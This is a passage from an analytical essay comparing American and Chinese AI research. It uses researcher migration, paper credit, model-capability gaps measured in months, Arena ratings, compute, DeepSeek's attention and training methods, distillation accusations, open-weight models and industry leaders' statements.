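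Following the same researchers over time is a better way to find out whether they are leaving the US. Sheehan and Zhuang did this with the 100 researchers in the 2019 sample who had first degrees from China and were at American institutions. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had gone to Chinese companies or universities, and three were in other countries.

The sample is small, so the true share who went to China could plausibly be from about 5% to 18%. Still, there was no mass return, despite visa trouble, the pandemic and a series of indictments of Chinese researchers, many of which collapsed. If the US is losing ground, it is mainly because fewer researchers are coming. A Stanford analysis cited by TIME found that more than half of the researchers behind DeepSeek's R1, the reasoning model that caused the "Sputnik moment", had never studied or worked outside China.

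The ten who went to China were unusually influential, which a headcount doesn't show. Two founded companies, two took leading roles at large technology firms, and five became professors at top Chinese universities. One of the founders, Yang Zhilin, earned a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon and then started Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models.

Conference data also miss researchers who do not publish. A researcher who moves from an American university to a company that keeps its work secret disappears from the NeurIPS author list, although they may be doing better research than before. This could be common, since 41 of the 87 who stayed in America now work for companies, and many of them moved there from universities. Google was the top institution in the 2022 talent study, and Peking University was the top one in 2025. Peking University has certainly grown, but Google may also be publishing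 less. Chinese companies keep some research secret too, so it is hard to say how large the error is, but it probably makes the US look weaker than it is, because the companies with the most capable models are American.

### Who should get credit for Chinese researchers in America?

ResNet, the design that made it practical to train very deep neural networks, counts as Chinese research if credit goes by where the researchers worked at the time, and as American if it goes by who owned the laboratory. Four researchers at Microsoft Research Asia in Beijing published it in 2016, and it shared CVPR's test-of-time prize in 2026. The first author, Kaiming He, went to school in Guangdong, later worked at Meta and is now a professor at MIT.

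Papers are usually credited to the country where the researchers work, so the US gets credit for the work of Chinese researchers there. American universities and companies pay for the research and provide the computers, and the companies own what their employees invent. MacroPolo (2019) argued that China has to keep talent as well as produce it. At that time, about three-quarters of the Chinese authors in a study covered by MIT Technology Review's *China’s path to AI domination has a problem* worked abroad. Many of those who work in the US learned to do research there as doctoral students.

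The case for crediting China is that it found and educated these researchers at its own expense. Some return to China with what they learned in American laboratories. An American lead that depends on attracting them is also less secure than one that depends on people trained at home, and by the figures above, up to half of the NeurIPS authors working in the US may have Chinese first degrees.

China leads by seven points if we sort the 2025 authors by workplace and by 44 if we sort them by first degree. Workplace seems right for judging whose research is better now, since a Stanford paper isn't Chinese research just because its author went to university in Wuhan. First degrees are more useful for guessing who will be ahead in ten years, as long as we also know how many graduates leave.

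Counting by ancestry makes no sense, because many Chinese Americans were born and educated in the US, and China did nothing to produce their work. One Silicon Valley entrepreneur quoted in the South China Morning Post concluded, partly in jest, that AI research is "basically a Chinese racket" after adding up mainland China, Hong Kong, Singapore and Chinese Americans.

### Papers that both countries wrote

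Some papers belong to both countries. WIRED found authors from both American and Chinese institutions on 141 of 5,290 papers at NeurIPS 2025, or just under 3%. CSET found that such collaborations made up 24% of each country's highly cited AI papers in 2019. These figures don't establish that collaboration has declined, because WIRED looked at papers from one conference and CSET looked at each country's highly cited papers.

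Much of the difference arises because WIRED divided the number of joint papers by all the papers at the conference, including those with no American or Chinese author, while CSET divided by one country's papers. WIRED's 141 joint papers would be about 6% of either the 2,450 American or the 2,370 Chinese papers at NeurIPS.

CSET's figures imply that joint US-China papers were about 9% of the world's highly cited AI papers. The two countries were level in 2019, so if each had 100 highly cited papers, 24 of them joint, they had 176 different papers between them, and 14% of those were joint. CSET says the two countries together published about 65% of the world's highly cited AI papers, and 14% of 65% is about 9%.

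That leaves a gap of 9% to 3%, or 24% to 6%. Part of it must be because CSET looked only at highly cited papers, which are unusually likely to be international collaborations. CSET also included journal articles and preprints, while WIRED looked at a single conference. Collaboration may well have fallen since 2019, and political tension has given researchers reasons to avoid it, but we would need the same count for both years to know.

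## Do frontier models and unpublished research show the US ahead?

The companies that make the best American models keep much of their work secret, so counts of papers and citations may miss the most important American research.

### What companies keep to themselves

Companies now do most of the work on leading models. Stanford HAI relies on a list of notable models that Epoch AI compiles by hand, using criteria such as advancing the state of the art, historical significance or high citation rates. Companies alone made 87 of the 95 notable models of 2025, and universities alone made one. But industry's papers among the 100 most-cited AI papers fell from 19 in 2022 to six in 2024. (Google contributed to seven of the 2024 papers, so the six are presumably papers that companies wrote without academic co-authors.)

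Developers did not release the training code for 80 of the 95 models and made it open source for only four. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have not disclosed the parameter counts or training data sizes of several of their largest recent models.

This secrecy can misdirect credit. OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, in September 2024, but did not explain how it had trained them. Four months later, DeepSeek published a detailed description of how it had trained its own reasoning model, R1. Researchers who want to cite a method cite DeepSeek, so China gets much of the credit in bibliometrics for an advance that an American company made first.

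CSET's count, which had the two countries level in 2019, included preprints, but it still left out research that was never made public.

Chinese companies also withhold work. At least half of China's 30 notable models came without training code, even if every notable model that included it was Chinese. Alibaba does not release the parameters of some of its strongest models, such as Qwen3-Max.

Unpublished research is not necessarily better than published research. A company's secrets may include failed experiments and tricks that its rivals have also found. If its secret research is better, that should eventually improve the company's models, which outsiders can test.

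### How many months behind are Chinese models?

The simplest comparison is the number of notable models. The US made 50 in 2025 and China made 30. For 2023, ITIF gave figures of 61 for the US and 15 for China. But counting models gives a minor release the same weight as a breakthrough, and OpenAI alone accounts for 19 of the 2025 models.

Measuring the model gap in months is more informative. Epoch AI combines results from many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. For each day, Epoch calculates how long ago the best American model scored no more than one point above that day's best Chinese model. From 2023 to the end of 2025, the gap averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14. It peaked in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March 2023.

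Most newer estimates compare open-weight models with closed ones. This is a reasonable substitute for comparing Chinese and American models, because the best open-weight models are Chinese and the best American models are closed. Epoch AI found that open-weight models trailed closed ones by an average of four months from January to May 2026. This method favors open-weight models, since Epoch counted one as having caught up unless the closed model was better by a statistically significant margin. When Epoch required a higher score, the gap grew to six months.

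The scores also suggest a gap of more than four months. Open-weight models were eight points behind on average, and Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared. At that rate, eight points is about seven months of progress.

The newest estimate is smaller. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) used a different index, from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. On December 3, the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, had a score that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier.

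The size of the gap depends on the date chosen, because it grows by a day every day until another Chinese model comes out. According to *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026), Moonshot began selling access to the model on October 23. The gap was 52 days then and 64 days on November 4, when Moonshot released the model's weights.

Gaps in test scores fluctuate for the same reason. At launch, Kimi K3.1 Pro was three points behind the leader on Artificial Analysis's separate Intelligence Index, and ahead of the best models from OpenAI and Google. Six weeks later, after Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.2, EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) put it 11 to 12 points behind the top closed models.

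The gap is wider in cybersecurity. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry found in October that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored about as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested slightly older Chinese models in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* and found a gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. Its American counterpart, CAISI, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model in cybersecurity when it came out, but significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

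Chinese models may also look better on public tests than they are. Developers can tune a model to a test whose questions they have seen, and Epoch suspects that the makers of open-weight models do this more aggressively. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 tests, found that open models trailed by four to six months on public tests but by eight to ten months on private ones.

All these estimates leave out unreleased models. Epoch warns that the leading closed laboratories sometimes hold back their best models, so the real gap may be larger. I therefore think three months is close to the minimum, and about six months is a better guess for general ability.

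### What does a 2.7% gap mean?

The most quoted figure of 2026 makes the gap look much smaller. *China has 'nearly erased' America's lead in AI* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports, using Stanford HAI's data, that in March the top American model, Claude Opus 4.6, led the top Chinese model, ByteDance's Dola-Seed 2.0, by 2.7%.

The figure comes from Arena, a website where people type a request, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Arena turns the votes into ratings like those used in chess. Claude had 1,503 points and Dola-Seed had 1,464, a difference of 39.

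Under the Elo formula used in chess, a model that is d points ahead should win 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)) of the votes. With the American model 39 points ahead, people should prefer it about 56% of the time. In May 2023 the difference was more than 300 points, which implies that people preferred the American model at least 85% of the time, so Chinese models have caught up a lot on this measure.

The 2.7% is the 39-point gap divided by a rating of 1,464, and it means very little because the scale has no natural zero. If Arena subtracted 1,000 points from every rating, the predicted votes would be the same, but the gap would become 8.4% (39/464).

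Even the 56% measures what voters like, and few voters can tell which of two long proofs is correct, though most can judge a wedding speech. On Epoch's index, which relies on tests with right answers, Claude Opus 4.6 was seven points ahead of Kimi K2.5, a leading Chinese model of the time, which is equal to about six months of progress.

The same caution applies to a more recent figure. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) cites a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that the gap fell from 15% early in the year to 9% in May and about 3% after a DeepSeek release in September. None of the estimates that measure the gap in months fell nearly that fast.

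### Better research or more computing power?

Building a good model takes chips as well as ideas, and the US has far more chips. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the US has received 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022, and China about 10%. According to Rogelberg, American private investment in AI was 23 times China's in 2025.

Chinese labs are about six months behind, which is impressive given their sevenfold disadvantage in computing power. Epoch's estimates for individual models also suggest that Chinese labs do well with the computing power they have. Alibaba and OpenAI released open-weight models within two weeks of each other in the summer of 2025, each trained with about 5 × 10^24 calculations. Alibaba's scored 145 on Epoch's index, compared with 140 for OpenAI's. The margins of error overlap slightly, though, and OpenAI kept its strongest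 models closed, so the comparison doesn't cover both companies' best work.

A more extreme example is Grok 4, from the American company xAI. Epoch roughly estimates that xAI used about 120 times as much computing power to train it as Moonshot used for Kimi K2 Thinking, but Grok 4 scored only two points higher. However, Moonshot released its model four months later, and reaching a level that someone else has already shown to be possible takes fewer resources.

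So the gap between American and Chinese models probably exaggerates how much better American researchers are. It may still accurately reflect how much better American research is, because AI researchers need computing power to run experiments, and a Chinese team without enough of it can't yet find out whether a good idea works at scale.

### How original is DeepSeek?

DeepSeek has published its methods in detail, so its work is a good test of the old complaint that Chinese researchers only improve on other people's ideas. Two of these methods have become especially well known.

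The first, multi-head latent attention, saves memory. When a language model generates text, it uses information from every earlier token (a word or part of a word). For each one it stores "keys", which help determine which tokens are relevant, and "values", which carry the information the model then uses. In a long conversation, these take up a lot of memory.

DeepSeek-V2, the 2024 model that introduced the method, has 128 attention heads, which are parts of the model that look back at the text separately. Normally each head would store a key and a value of 128 numbers each, for a total of 32,768 numbers per token in every layer. DeepSeek-V2 instead compresses the keys and values into a shared summary of 512 numbers and stores another 64 to record the token's position. The total is 576 numbers, about 98% fewer. The model learns during training how to make the summary and how to recover the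 keys and values from it.

Google researchers had worked on the same problem. In 2019 one of them proposed that all heads share a single key and value, and in 2023 a team proposed sharing them within groups of heads. Sharing saves memory but tends to make the model slightly worse. DeepSeek reported that its compression saved memory without making the model worse.

The second method, group relative policy optimization, reduces the computing power needed to train a model by trial and error. The model answers a question, receives a reward if the answer is good, and becomes more likely to give similar answers. The standard method, which OpenAI published in 2017, also trains a second model, often about as large as the first, to predict rewards, so that each reward can be compared with the expected one.

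DeepSeek got rid of the second model. Its method samples a group of answers to the same question and scores each one by comparing it with the rest:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose the model gives four answers and only one is right, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. The right answer scores +1.73 and each wrong answer scores −0.58, so training pushes the model towards the right one. If all four answers are right or all four are wrong, the model learns nothing from that question.

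Comparing an answer with other samples was not a new idea either, and DeepSeek kept much of OpenAI's method. Researchers in Singapore later argued that dividing by the standard deviation is a mistake because it gives too much weight to very easy or very hard questions.

Other developers have found both methods useful. Moonshot used latent attention in Kimi K2, and the French company Mistral used it in Mistral Large 3. Alibaba, Mistral and the Allen Institute have trained models with group relative policy optimization or variants of it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't say whether they use either method.

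I think this is original research by any normal standard. DeepSeek found new solutions to problems that other good researchers were working on, and its competitors adopted them. But neither method is as important as the transformer, which came from Google, or reasoning models, which OpenAI introduced.

The main challenge to DeepSeek's originality is the accusation of distillation, or training on the outputs of another company's models. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had seen signs that DeepSeek had done this with its models. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, another Chinese company, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, but attributed only about 150,000 of those exchanges to DeepSeek. OpenAI and Anthropic compete with DeepSeek and hold most of the evidence themselves. DeepSeek denied deliberately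 training R1 on OpenAI's outputs, but acknowledged that some of those outputs were in the web pages it had used to train R1's underlying model.

Distillation could explain part of a Chinese model's score, which makes the gap between US and Chinese models a worse measure of Chinese research. But it doesn't make DeepSeek's published methods less original. Distillation can't explain latent attention, for example, because a model's answers don't reveal how its memory works.

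Using the gap as a forecast has the same problem. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) distinguish China's own chips, talent and data from what it gets from the US, including smuggled chips and distillation. If much of China's progress comes from the US, a slowdown at American companies would make Chinese companies catch up more slowly.

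### Who leads in open-weight models?

China has a small lead in open-weight models. Raschka gives Kimi K3.1 Pro a score of 337 and the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, a score of 323. Anthropic's closed models took about three months to go from the lower score to the higher one. The US used to lead in open-weight models. Meta's Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind the best closed models when it came out in July 2024, while DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind when it came out six months later.

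China was also slightly ahead in downloads. Researchers at MIT and Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, found that Chinese developers had about 17% of downloads of new models in the year to August 2025, and American developers had about 16%. Downloads are a crude measure, because automated systems may download the same model thousands of times.

Chinese models do better still on OpenRouter, a service that lets developers choose among many companies' models. China Daily reports that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was the most-used model there in the 30 days to October 7, with about 85 trillion tokens, and that a Z.ai model came third. But OpenRouter's users are not typical, since many companies buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic, and price matters a great deal to those that use OpenRouter.

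China leads in open-weight models partly because American companies choose not to release the weights of their best models. They could retake the lead by doing so. Still, academics everywhere can study and modify Chinese models in ways they can't with Claude or GPT, so Chinese work influences published research more than its rank in overall performance would suggest.

### What do the people building the models think?

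People who build models or sell chips know things that outsiders don't, but nearly all of them have a stake in which country is seen as ahead. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, told the Financial Times in November 2025 that China was going to win the AI race, then said in a statement that China was "nanoseconds behind" the US. Nvidia wants to sell more chips to China, and its case against export controls is stronger if they have already failed to hold China back.

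Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, supports those controls. In January 2025 he wrote that DeepSeek had roughly matched American models seven to ten months older, at a lower cost, and that this was about what you would expect from the normal fall in costs. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said in January 2026 that Chinese companies were perhaps only months behind but had not yet shown that they could innovate beyond the frontier. Both run companies that compete with DeepSeek.

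Some Chinese researchers are more optimistic. Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University told China Daily that China was two to three years behind before DeepSeek's breakthrough but only two to three months behind afterwards. Zhang leads a Chinese AI institute and was speaking to a state newspaper. His figure of two to three years also looks wrong, since the gap Epoch measured never exceeded 14 months.

Chinese founders have often been more critical of their own industry. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that people talked about a gap of one or two years between Chinese and American AI, but that the real gap was between originality and imitation. The remark also served to advertise DeepSeek, which Liang presented as an exception.

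At a conference in Beijing in January 2026, Lin Junyang, then the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, said a Chinese company had at most a 20% chance of overtaking the leading American ones within three to five years. Lin said American companies had far more computing power and could use it for new research, while Chinese companies used most of theirs to serve customers. Lin may have had an incentive to emphasize this gap, because it supports the case for giving Chinese researchers more chips.

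Tang Jie, the founder of Z.ai, warned at the same event that the gap might be widening, and that Chinese successes with open-weight models drew attention away from the models American companies kept closed. Z.ai had listed its shares in Hong Kong only days earlier, so Tang had a strong reason to say the opposite. I give that warning more weight than most of the others, although Chinese models have improved a great deal since.
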